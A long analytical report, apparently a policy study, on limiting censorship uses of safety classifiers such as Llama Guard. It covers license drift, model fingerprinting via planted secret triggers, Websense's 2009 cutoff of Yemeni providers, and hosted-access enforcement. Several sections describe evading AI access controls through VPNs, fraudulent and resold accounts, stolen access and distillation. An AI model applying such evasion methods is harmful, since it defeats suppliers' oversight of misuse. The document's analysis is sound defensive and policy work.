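| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. These organizations have lawyers and chose the licenses themselves, so it is hard to believe they left out the license text to escape its terms.

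Jewitt and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models and applications to the design of the two websites. GitHub organizes a project around its files, and developers there expect a file called LICENSE. On Hugging Face, an uploader enters the license as a label in the model's description, and the page displays that label even if the files don't include the license text.

They also checked whether applications preserved the copyright notice when the model had both documents. Only 121 of 2,104 links did, or 5.75 percent. The search ignored capitals and punctuation but otherwise required the exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrased credit. It may also have counted programs that fetch a model without distributing it. Still, about 94 percent of these applications lacked a notice that nobody had much reason to remove. In the 2025 audit, more than 99 percent of applications that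 used models with AI-specific licenses lacked such a license. The two figures measure different things, but their closeness suggests that most restrictions would disappear from applications even if no developer objected to them.

Other evidence also points to carelessness. Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's description is, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of these descriptions contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A person who lets software write the description probably hasn't thought hard about the license. The researchers in the 2025 audit calculated that developers could have avoided 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications just by choosing a different license for the application. The researchers blame convenience, limited knowledge of licensing and possibly the platforms' default settings.

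Some people bypass access controls deliberately. The user who offered copies to refused applicants knew that the developer had turned them away, and whoever named an account "project-free-llama" probably objected to Meta's terms. People who want to avoid a form don't necessarily want to censor or defraud anyone, but a security service can use their copies equally well whether they made them for convenience or in protest.

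License drift does not change what the ministry does, because it would have ignored the terms anyway. Drift weakens the restriction mainly for law-abiding companies, the users it was most likely to influence. In the deterrence test, a company avoids a forbidden use because it can estimate the chance of discovery, p, and the penalty, S. A company that sees only an MIT label will put both at zero. It might then sell an army a filter built on Llama Guard, breaching a ban it would have obeyed had it known.

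### Tracing copies

A developer can find exact copies of a model by comparing hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a site such as Hugging Face could search automatically for unaltered copies of Llama Guard. The method fails if someone compresses or retrains the model, because even a small change to the file produces a different hash. It also finds only public copies, which are already easy to find when their owners post them under the name "Llama Guard".

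The gate also doesn't help trace a leak to its source. Every approved applicant downloads the same files, so a copy found on a ministry's server doesn't show which applicant it came from. To trace it, a developer would have to give each applicant a slightly different version and record the differences.

Family trees such as those of Laufer and colleagues depend on what uploaders declare. In the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6 percent of about 1.9 million models had a declared parent. Many of the others may not have one, but a person who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. Laufer and colleagues cite attempts to work out the family tree from the weights themselves. Models with larger weights tend to be nearer the top of the tree, but this statistical tendency is far from proof that one particular file came from another.

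Model fingerprinting aims to provide stronger proof in two main ways. An investigator who has the suspect file can compare its weights, or the patterns they produce inside the model, with the original's. Retraining usually changes these only slightly, so a close match is hard to explain as coincidence. An investigator who can only send text to the model needs a fingerprint that the developer planted in advance by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input.

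A planted fingerprint could in principle work on a censor's filter from outside. Suppose Meta had trained Llama Guard to flag five meaningless phrases that other filters normally let through. A researcher could post them on a social network that the ministry controls and see whether they disappear. If another filter would remove each phrase one time in ten, and the removals are independent, the chance that it removes all five is

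0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. (Both the phrases and the rate are invented.)

The removals might not be independent. A spam filter that deletes all nonsense would remove all five phrases, so the researcher would also have to post similar phrases that Llama Guard had not learned to flag and check that those stayed up. Retraining the model on the ministry's own rules might erase the fingerprint. Publishing the result would also let other misusers learn the phrases and train their copies to ignore them. Meta's description of Llama Guard 3-1B mentions no fingerprint, though a developer that had planted one would have good reason to keep it secret.

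Even a successful match would identify only the model. Meta would still have to find out what the ministry was doing with it and whether that broke the license. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether users obey a license were "severely lacking". They proposed more public places to report violations, similar to the forums where open-source programmers discuss license problems. Small developers would benefit most, since they rarely have staff to look for misuse.

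If tracing stays this weak, McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers may instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. A developer could, for example, remove knowledge of a weapon from a model that writes text. Limiting a guard model this way is much harder, because it has to recognize criticism of a mayor whether the operator wants to protect that criticism or delete it.

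## Cutting off updates: the Websense web filter in Yemen

Once someone has saved a copy of Llama Guard, Meta has no technical control over it. Makers of older web filters had more power over their customers, who needed regular updates to the list of websites to block. In August 2009, the American company Websense cut off updates to two internet providers in Yemen. Websense made web filters for companies and other organizations and had a public policy against government censorship, but the providers had used its product to block news and opposition sites. This case is the closest precedent for a safety tool being used for censorship against its maker's stated policy.

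### How a web filter works

An internet provider runs the filter on its own equipment, between its subscribers and the web. When a subscriber requests a page, the software looks up the address in a list that sorts websites into categories, such as pornography, gambling and proxies (sites that help people reach blocked pages). If the provider blocks the site's category, the subscriber gets a notice or an error message instead of the page.

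Websense compiles the list of websites that its filter uses. *West Censoring East* (Noman and York, 2011) reports that the list covered more than 26 million websites in over 90 categories, and that the company sorted them with human reviewers and classification software. The list needs constant additions because new sites keep appearing. Websense's manual for a later version of the product describes software that downloads changes daily by default.

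Providers can also add sites to the blocklist themselves. They need to do this for political censorship because an American vendor has little reason to track small Yemeni opposition sites. Noman and York found that commercial lists covered Arabic content less thoroughly than English content, and that state-run providers blocked local forums, blogs and opposition sites that the vendors had missed.

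### From the policy to the cutoff

Websense promised not to sell to governments or internet providers "engaged in any sort of government-imposed censorship", and to withdraw its technology if it later discovered such use. It made an exception for government programs that blocked child pornography or kept minors away from pornography, as long as adults could get access by proving their age. Unlike Meta's policy, this one gave Yemeni officials no grounds to argue that it allowed whatever local law allowed.

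Yemen's use of Websense had been public for years. The OpenNet Initiative, a group of university researchers who tested for internet censorship worldwide, had found it at both of the country's providers, YemenNet and TeleYemen. Deibert wrote in *Internet Filtering in Yemen. Yet Another Western Filtering Story* that the finding raised "serious questions about accountability" for the company. The early tests found no blocking of political sites. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *Internet Filtering in Yemen in 2004-2005*, the providers mainly blocked pornography and other sexual content, and TeleYemen used its own "User-Defined" category mostly for sites about religion and converting Muslims.

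The censorship then spread to political sites. YemenNet blocked several news and opposition sites during the presidential election of September 2006, and the Yemen Times' *Internet censorship in Yemen* (2008) counted at least 17 censored news and opinion sites. The OpenNet Initiative's *Yemen*, a country profile from August 2009, lists the Yemeni Socialist Party's site among those blocked. Visitors to blocked sex sites saw a notice that the provider had blocked the site, but visitors to blocked opposition sites got an error message and might have blamed a bad connection.

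A reader brought the 2009 findings to the technology site Slashdot, and Websense responded within days. In a statement reproduced in the OpenNet Initiative's *Websense Bars Yemen's Government from Further Software Updates*, the company said it believed it had identified the providers' subscriptions and had stopped their list downloads. *U.S. Products Help Block Mideast Web* (Sonne and Stecklow, 2011) quotes its general counsel as saying that "on rare occasion things can slip through the cracks". There is no record of Websense acting on the earlier findings, so publicity may have done more than detection to prompt the cutoff.

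### A filter with too few licenses

YemenNet's filter had never worked reliably, because the provider had not bought enough user licenses. In the 2004–2005 study, the OpenNet Initiative found that YemenNet could filter 10,000 people at a time but had more than 65,000 subscribers.

The group's reports differ on what happened when more than 10,000 people were online. According to the first study, only the users beyond the first 10,000 escaped the filter, but according to later ones, everyone did. A later Websense manual fits the first account better, since it describes an option to permit or block requests from the extra users, though the software may have changed in the meantime.

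TeleYemen, unlike YemenNet, had a license for every user. In tests for the OpenNet Initiative's *Internet Filtering in Yemen in 2006-2007*, TeleYemen blocked almost all the sites with pornography, sex education or privacy tools. YemenNet blocked very few sites, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the tests from other locations. The license limit, which Websense presumably set to get paid, had opened more of the web to Yemenis than the company's anti-censorship policy had.

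The license shortage also makes it hard to measure what the cutoff achieved. If a blocked site became available in late 2009, the reason could have been an outdated list or more users online than YemenNet had licenses for.

### Signs of continued updates

Shortly before the cutoff, Bennett Haselton, a critic of filtering software, discussed what it might achieve in *Yemenis Should Be Incensed At Websense*, published on Slashdot. Haselton expected the existing block list to keep working while new proxies and adult sites got through. The providers might put up with that, buy a new subscription through a shell company abroad, or switch to a competitor, SmartFilter. Haselton thought a cutoff worthwhile even if it disrupted the censorship for only a few months. The Register's *Websense yanks censorware from Yemen* likewise predicted that the filter would keep running but become less reliable.

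A year later, YemenNet was apparently still receiving updates. In August 2010, the OpenNet Initiative found that YemenNet had blocked the group's website as a "Proxy Anonymizer". Websense's list had the site in its "Proxy Avoidance" category, although the group offered no such service. About ten days later, Websense moved the site to "Educational Institution", and soon afterward people in Yemen could open it. Noman and York say this suggests, but does not prove, that Websense's categories were still reaching Yemen.

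A second case makes it less likely that someone at YemenNet unblocked the site by hand. YemenNet blocked York's personal website shortly after York published a post there in 2010 about the filtering of sexual content. Websense listed the address as a sex site when it began with "www" but had no category for it without the prefix, and YemenNet blocked only the "www" version. A censor working by hand would be unlikely to make the same distinction. The post appeared months after the supposed cutoff in August 2009, so a list frozen then probably would not have included the site.

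According to the manual for version 8.0, a later release, Websense stops enforcing the customer's rules if its list is more than 14 days old. If the version in Yemen did the same, YemenNet could not have kept filtering for a year with an old copy of the list. But Haselton and The Register both expected an old copy to keep working, and the 2009 version may not have had this cutoff.

It is unknown how YemenNet could have kept getting updates. Websense may have overlooked a subscription, or YemenNet may have bought one under another name. Websense declined to comment when the Wall Street Journal asked about the findings.

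### The switch to Netsweeper

Tests in January 2011 showed that YemenNet was using a filter from Netsweeper, a Canadian company that advertised its product as able to meet government rules "based on social, religious or political ideals". Its sales director, Scott O'Neill, told the Journal that Netsweeper could no more control its customers' filtering than Ford could control how people drive.

Dalek, Haselton and colleagues later confirmed the switch with an experiment, described in *A Method for Identifying and Confirming the Use of URL Filtering Products*. They set up 12 new proxy sites and submitted six to Netsweeper for classification. YemenNet then blocked all six. Its filtering was still inconsistent, however, and sometimes seemed to go offline.

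Netsweeper's filter also stayed in use after the government that installed it lost control of the capital. Houthi rebels seized the city in September 2014 and gained control of YemenNet. Citizen Lab's *Information Controls during Military Operations* (2015) reports that YemenNet was using Netsweeper to block critical news sites, showing users false "Not Found" messages. It also blocked every Israeli address tested except one that did not exist. The Israeli sites were in a custom category that YemenNet's staff had probably created.

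Citizen Lab also tested whether Netsweeper was still supplying YemenNet. YemenNet's filter was supposed to refer unfamiliar sites to Netsweeper's computers for classification. The researchers created six harmless websites and had someone in Yemen visit three. Less than a second after each visit, a computer at an American hosting company requested the same page. No request followed for the other three sites, or when someone visited the sites through a provider that did not use Netsweeper. The researchers could not trace the requests to Netsweeper with certainty, but they judged it highly likely that the company was still supplying YemenNet. Netsweeper had not answered their letter by publication.

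### SmartFilter and Squid

SmartFilter's owner, McAfee, had no public policy on government use. Providers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman and Tunisia had used the product, and a McAfee spokesman said that what customers did with it was "beyond our control". That was only partly true, because McAfee still decided which category each site belonged to. In January 2011, Bahrain, Kuwait and the Emirates blocked the blog of Amira al-Hussaini, an editor at the news site Global Voices, after SmartFilter wrongly listed it as pornography.

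In 2005, SmartFilter's previous owner, Secure Computing, objected to its use in Iran, where American law prohibited sales. The company said that it had sold no licenses there, that Iranian providers were using the software illegally and that it was taking steps to stop them. The objection did not extend to countries where sales were legal. Dalek and colleagues confirmed that providers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were still using SmartFilter in 2013.

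Noman and York found that three Syrian internet providers had used Squid to block websites, including opposition sites. Squid is a free program that stores copies of frequently requested web pages so that they load faster and use less bandwidth. The US National Science Foundation funded it, and its license, the GNU General Public License, does not restrict what people use it for. The providers had no vendor that could object or cancel a subscription. But Squid does not come with a list of pornography and proxy sites, so a provider has to compile one or get one elsewhere.

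### What the cutoff cost the censor

In the deterrence test, the penalty S was the loss of Websense's updates until YemenNet found a replacement, plus the cost of switching. Suppose a current list was worth $5,000 a month more to YemenNet than an old one, and a new filter cost $20,000 to install (both numbers are invented). If YemenNet had gone without updates for the 17 months from August 2009 to January 2011 and then installed a new filter, the cutoff would have cost it 17 × $5,000 + $20,000 = $105,000. If it had restored the updates after one month through another subscription, it would have lost only $5,000 from the missed updates. The evidence from August 2010 makes the second case more plausible, though the length of any interruption is unknown.

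Once Netsweeper was running, even a complete cutoff would have deprived YemenNet only of V, Websense's advantage over the substitute. V may have been close to zero, since both companies offered about 90 categories. Yemen eventually stopped using Websense for censorship, as Websense's policy required, but YemenNet may have switched for another reason, such as price. Yemenis gained little from the change of supplier. If every company with a comparable list had refused to supply YemenNet, V would have been a commercial filter's advantage over something like Squid with a homemade list.

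That difference depends on what a government wants to block. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*US company admits its technology has been used by Syrian government*, 2011) that no authoritarian government except possibly China could keep up with the world's pornography sites and every change to Facebook and Skype. He said the others depended on continuous support from Western vendors.

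A government needs much less help to block its domestic opposition. In 2011, Blue Coat, another American company, admitted that 13 of its filtering devices had reached Syria through Dubai despite American export controls, according to EFF's *Blue Coat Acknowledges Syrian Government Use of Its Products* (2011). Blue Coat said the devices had no access to its main list. Yet they blocked about 6 percent of the more than 750 million requests they logged over about two weeks that summer, according to RPX's *Blue Coat Appliances Used by Syria to Block and Monitor Web Usage*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting. They also blocked or recorded at least 26,700 attempts to reach sites about the opposition or the uprising. Blue Coat cut off the devices' support contracts but could not turn them off remotely.

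Cutting off updates is least effective against the political censorship that Websense's policy was meant to prevent, because a ministry can add a few dozen opposition sites to the blocklist by hand. It has more trouble keeping up with new proxies, so a real cutoff would have helped mainly Yemenis who knew how to use a proxy.

### What carries over to a guard model

A guard model does not need the updates that Websense could withhold. If someone posts a complaint about Mayor Ruiz on a new website, a list-based web filter will let it through until somebody adds the address. A guard model classifies the text itself, so it can block the complaint immediately. The model also needs no user licenses, so a ministry can filter as many people as its computers can handle.

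Guard models become outdated as people invent slang or code words to get past them, and a developer could withhold newer versions from a censor. But the censor can add the new words to its rules or retrain the model without the developer's help. A supplier that keeps the model on its own computers can suspend an account, which is much closer to what Websense tried to do.

Citizen Lab's test detected the filter's requests to an outside server, so it would not work on a guard model running offline either. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, suggested that vendors could make their filters report what customers were blocking, though customers would dislike it. A guard model's developer could build such a feature, or an expiry date, into the program that runs the model, but anyone with the weights could run them with a different program.

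A censor who loses one guard model can still switch to another, just as YemenNet switched to Netsweeper. An openly licensed guard model also has Squid's main advantage for a censor, which is that no supplier can cut it off. Unlike Squid, it can already sort new content, a service Websense's customers had to keep paying for.

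## Access through a hosted service

A ministry that filters posts with a hosted classifier has to send each post to the supplier's computers for labeling. The supplier may be able to read the posts, and it can stop labeling them at any time. This would cut off the whole filter, whereas Websense could withhold only new entries for the blocklist already on YemenNet's machines. Hosted access is therefore, in principle, a stronger limit on misuse than a license or a gated download. But suppliers catch only some misusers and miss an unknown number of others, and people they ban often come back.

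### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a trained model without giving them a file they could copy.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement had the complete chatbot. Guard models present the same difficulty, because if a developer publishes enough of Llama Guard to protect a forum, someone else can use it to censor one.

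A hosted service needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as removing a capability from the model, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers, watching their traffic or limiting the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3, an early hosted language model, into those it generally allowed, banned or judged case by case. It could also change these rules later, which a developer can't do for a model already on other people's computers.

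Shevlane also reviewed ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or add extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone retrains it. These methods might have made Llama Guard harder to repurpose. But Shevlane considers them less secure than hosting, and the developer still can't see what users do with the model.

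One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power, especially when they profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. Handcuffs, for instance, are widely available but mainly help the police, who have legal authority to use them. The same applies to guard models, because a forum owner and a ministry can both download a filter, but only the ministry can make every platform in the country use it. The objection about accountability is harder to answer while companies still make most of these decisions, including ones that shut out lawful users abroad.

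Shevlane notes that hosting may also cost too much for small developers and academic laboratories, and suggests a shared platform that would host their models and decide who gets access. Without one, a small group that wants to give away a guard model may have to publish the weights because it can't afford the servers.

### From registration to suspension

OpenAI's Moderation API is a simple example. Customers register for a key that identifies their account, and they send it with every request. The service returns a score for each of its fixed categories, such as harassment, violence and self-harm. None of them covers criticism of officials, so a ministry could use the service to find abusive complaints about Mayor Ruiz but not merely critical ones.

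Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has fixed categories, but it has also let customers add lists of forbidden terms and define their own categories. A games company can use these to block cheating offers, and a censor could use them to block a politician's name. Hosted general-purpose models are more flexible still, since they can apply whatever content policy the customer types in. A supplier that gives customers more freedom has to rely more on checking who they are and what they do.

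Registration gives the supplier an email address, usually a payment method, and the internet address from which the customer connects. These details can help in a later investigation. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing messages and malware. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

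The supplier can compare the customer's apparent location with a list of countries it serves. OpenAI does not allow access from several countries, including China, Russia and North Korea. For some products, it also asks for proof of identity.

Once an account is active, the supplier can log the customer's requests, but privacy promises may limit what it keeps. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed no abuse-monitoring logs for the moderation endpoint, while most of its text-generating services had such logs kept for up to 30 days. Microsoft said that Azure AI Content Safety did not store customers' text, except for their lists of forbidden terms. These policies are sensible for customers that screen private messages, but they also mean that a safety classifier's supplier may know less about how customers use it than a chatbot's supplier does.

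OpenAI detects forbidden use by looking for patterns of behavior across many requests. A single request to translate a text or fix some code rarely reveals its purpose, and OpenAI says that such ambiguous requests make up a "meaningful share" of the harmful activity it finds. Tips from other companies also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to message their targets.

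If the investigators conclude that an account has broken the rules, the supplier closes it and often looks for related accounts. OpenAI typically passes identifying details to other companies and sometimes to the authorities. In the case WhatsApp reported, OpenAI also took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, but did not say what those steps were.

### OpenAI's enforcement record

The October 2025 report counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024, or about two a month. No newer total appears to be public, but OpenAI's reports from February to October 2026 describe at least 13 further cases. Examples from the 2025 report, OpenAI's update of February 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) give an idea of the range:

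| Reported | Users | What they wanted from ChatGPT | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A person who claimed to have a government client, possibly in China | Plans and promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content | OpenAI banned the user but could not tell whether the tool was in use |
| October 2025 | Russian-speaking criminals | Code for stealing passwords and hiding malware | ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests but wrote parts that looked harmless on their own |
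| February 2026 | A person linked to Chinese law enforcement | A plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it |
| February 2026 | Scammers, very likely in Cambodia | Messages for a fake dating service | OpenAI banned the accounts; the scam had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month |
| June 2026 | Likely Chinese users who wrote like police staff | A concept for a system to monitor online opinion | ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it |
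| August 2026 | Operators very likely in Russia | Posts promoting a supposed research institute | OpenAI banned the accounts; the institute's articles had not come from ChatGPT |

Some of the state-linked users wanted help surveilling particular groups or people. One asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Others asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not answer either question. OpenAI thought these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own initiative, not institutions adopting it.

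Many of the misusers revealed what they were doing in their own requests. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, more than 100 tactics and specific hashtags. OpenAI's investigators then found those hashtags on social media. In the dating scam, some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

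People are much less likely to reveal themselves this way when they use a classifier. A ministry that sends posts for labeling has no reason to attach its internal reports. None of the cases in the table involved a hosted safety classifier, and only the dating scam is known to have included an API customer, meaning one whose own software sent requests to OpenAI's models. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can catch careless chatbot users, but little evidence that it would notice a program that labels posts all day without revealing its purpose.

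The effect of the bans is also uncertain. As with Peer Review, the earlier protest-monitoring case, the users who designed surveillance tools generally did not run them on OpenAI's models, so losing their accounts did not stop the tools. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developers abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. This suggests that the models added little harm, but also that the developers lost little when OpenAI banned them.

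OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't examine the accounts or check how many cases it left out. Some findings have outside support, such as public FBI warnings about one of the scams. The reports also promote OpenAI's political position that American companies build "democratic AI" in competition with China.

### Country and ownership checks

A country block based on internet addresses is easy to evade. The Chinese users in the June 2026 report and the Russian users in the August report all reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that two groups banned that October did the same. These cases show that people working on behalf of states, or in their interests, regularly get past the block,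 but its failure rate can't be calculated from them because OpenAI doesn't say how many people it turned away.

Anthropic restricts access to its Claude models by ownership as well as by country. It does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms based in a country it doesn't serve, even if the company itself is in a country it does serve, such as Singapore. To enforce the ban, Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer, and a customer with the right documents can still buy access for somebody else.

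In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed, so limiting each account's requests would not have helped much.

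The companies accessed Claude through services that resell access to it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, internet addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. By then, millions of exchanges had already taken place. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in emphasizing the threat.

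Three US agencies have since made similar accusations. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they named six Chinese companies in September 2026 and said the companies' campaigns went back to at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used American models from several suppliers, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's checks.

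OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first visible in early July 2026, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. The attempt involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). By November, OpenAI was banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company statement.

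Those weekly bans can't be added to the 40 networks, because the networks are investigated groups, some of them small, while the bans apply to individual accounts, many of which may belong to the same few resellers. A rising number of bans could mean that OpenAI detects more, that more people are trying, or that the same people keep returning.

Distillation also undermines the main advantage of hosting, which is that the user never gets the model. Someone who collects enough labels from a hosted classifier could train a similar one to run privately and keep using it after being banned. Suppliers can make the copy worse by revealing less. In an OpenAI experiment that 新智元 describes, models trained on another model's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries and final answers. A hosted guard model that returns only a label would probably be harder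 to copy than one that also explains its decisions, but honest customers would lose the explanations too.

### Identity checks

Some suppliers now ask certain customers to prove who they are. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through the API. The document had to come from a country OpenAI serves and could verify only one organization every 90 days. In early 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified security professionals do more hacking-related work with its models than ordinary users can.

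An identity check makes it harder to replace a banned account, because the user needs another person's document as well as another email address. It can't show what the user will do with the access or who is paying for it. OpenAI also designed these programs for its more powerful models, and a company has less reason to demand a passport from someone who wants to screen forum posts for threats.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a service's checks are only as effective as the weakest of them. In February 2026, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these most often. Neither company appears to have published the share of fraudulent applicants that its checks stop. Checking nationality would be even harder, as Anthropic found in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order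 led it to turn off two models for everyone.

Even imperfect checks can deter a user if bans come often. In the deterrence test, someone who gets around a gated download pays the cost C once, but someone who uses a hosted service pays again after every ban. Suppose a ministry gains $50,000 a year from a hosted classifier and spreads its requests over 100 accounts, for which a reseller charges $50 each. If the supplier closes each account 20 times a year, the ministry spends

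100 × 20 × $50 = $100,000

on replacements and would do better to stop. If the supplier closes each account only four times a year, the cost is $20,000 and the ministry continues. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out the trouble caused when the filter stops working.) Identity checks raise the price of each account and better detection raises the number of bans, so each makes the other more effective.

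Stolen access is cheaper for the thief, since the real customer pays the bill. It also makes a registration check nearly useless, because the account belongs to someone who has already passed it. The group that Microsoft sued in December 2024 had used stolen access to get into the company's hosted OpenAI service. A supplier may notice a sudden change in a customer's traffic, and the customer may notice a higher bill, but a thief who makes light use of a large company's account could go unnoticed by both.

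### Why censorship is hard to recognize

Anthropic says that distillation stands out because it involves huge numbers of repetitive requests on a few subjects. Ordinary content moderation looks much the same. A newspaper that screens its comments sends the same rules thousands of times a day, each time with a different comment, and a ministry screening posts would do the same. A supplier can't tell the newspaper from the ministry by volume or repetition, so it has to look at the rules and the text being screened.

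If the ministry writes "forbid accusations against officials" in its content policy, a supplier that reads the policy has a good clue that the ministry is censoring criticism. But the ministry can use vaguer words, such as "destabilizing rumors", and many lawful platforms have rules against false information. If the service uses fixed categories, the customer doesn't submit any rules. The customer can also censor after the service returns its scores. For example, a platform might delete mildly rude comments about the president but leave equally rude ones about the opposition. The supplier would see similar comments with similar scores and wouldn't learn which ones the platform deleted.

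The problem is worse when few customers are censors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are censors, and that its detector flags 90 percent of the censors and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18 censors and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to censors. Closing every flagged account would cut off the filters of about 1,000 forums, shops and newspapers. To avoid that, people would have to investigate each account, often in a language and political setting they don't know well.

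Misusers can make detection harder by dividing up their work. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes Korean-language accounts that seemed to belong to one malware operation, each doing one narrow task, such as setting up a server or adapting a browser extension. Other misusers use several companies' models. The Chinese phishing group looked into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, and OpenAI couldn't see whether it had done so. Companies can share what they know about such groups, and OpenAI once connected two influence operations because Anthropic had published its findings.

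### States that keep their data at home

Many censors may never use a foreign service because they fear exposure or a sudden cutoff. The Chinese law-enforcement user's editing requests, for example, inadvertently revealed an operation that employed hundreds. If fear of exposure keeps a ministry off a hosted service, the restriction has prevented misuse without any ban, but OpenAI's figures can't include such cases.

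The same user's reports suggest what such a ministry would do instead. They described widespread use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with downloadable models on local computers, and trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 by teams in one province. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The campaign against Takaichi is a clearer case of substitution. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan in mid-October 2025, and OpenAI could compare that plan to a status report on much the same campaign from about two weeks later. The refusal inconvenienced the user somewhat. The campaign attracted very little attention, but OpenAI doesn't attribute that to the refusal.

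Some people who work for governments are less cautious. One group in OpenAI's June 2026 report probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It used ChatGPT despite the country block and the availability of Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why. Employees may have preferred ChatGPT, whatever their clients' policy was.

A government can also use a foreign hosted model indirectly, through a company that uses the foreign model to help develop its own. In the DeepSeek campaign, some requests asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the answers for training its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, this is the closest documented case to hosted AI helping with political censorship. DeepSeek needed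 only temporary access, because once it had the answers, it could train and run its models without Claude, even if its accounts were closed.

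## Publishing the policy and keeping the weights

A supplier that hosts a classifier has to keep checking for customers who misuse it. A developer can avoid this by keeping the classifier for its own use and publishing only what others can learn from, such as its content policy, harm categories or training method. A ministry then has no weights to run and no account to abuse. It can still use the published rules or method, but how much they help depends on what else it can download.

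### Three partial releases

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the filters it developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects. A language model uses the list to write example conversations, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. The paper includes a constitution for chemical weapons, the training formula and tips for reproducing the work. Anthropic kept the trained filters private and left some details out of the paper for security.

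Anthropic revealed much less about its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from that list and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The public announcement includes neither the list nor the classifier.

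OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents six content policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI wrote them as prompts that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. It had already released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, but not those of Safety Reasoner, a stronger internal model. It also says the six policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal rules.

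| Release | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters, 2025 | Method and an example constitution | Trained classifiers and some details |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier, 2025 | Outline of the method and test results | Classifier and the government's list |
| OpenAI's teen policies, 2026 | Six policies, ready to use | Safety Reasoner and the full internal rules |

### When training fixes the rules

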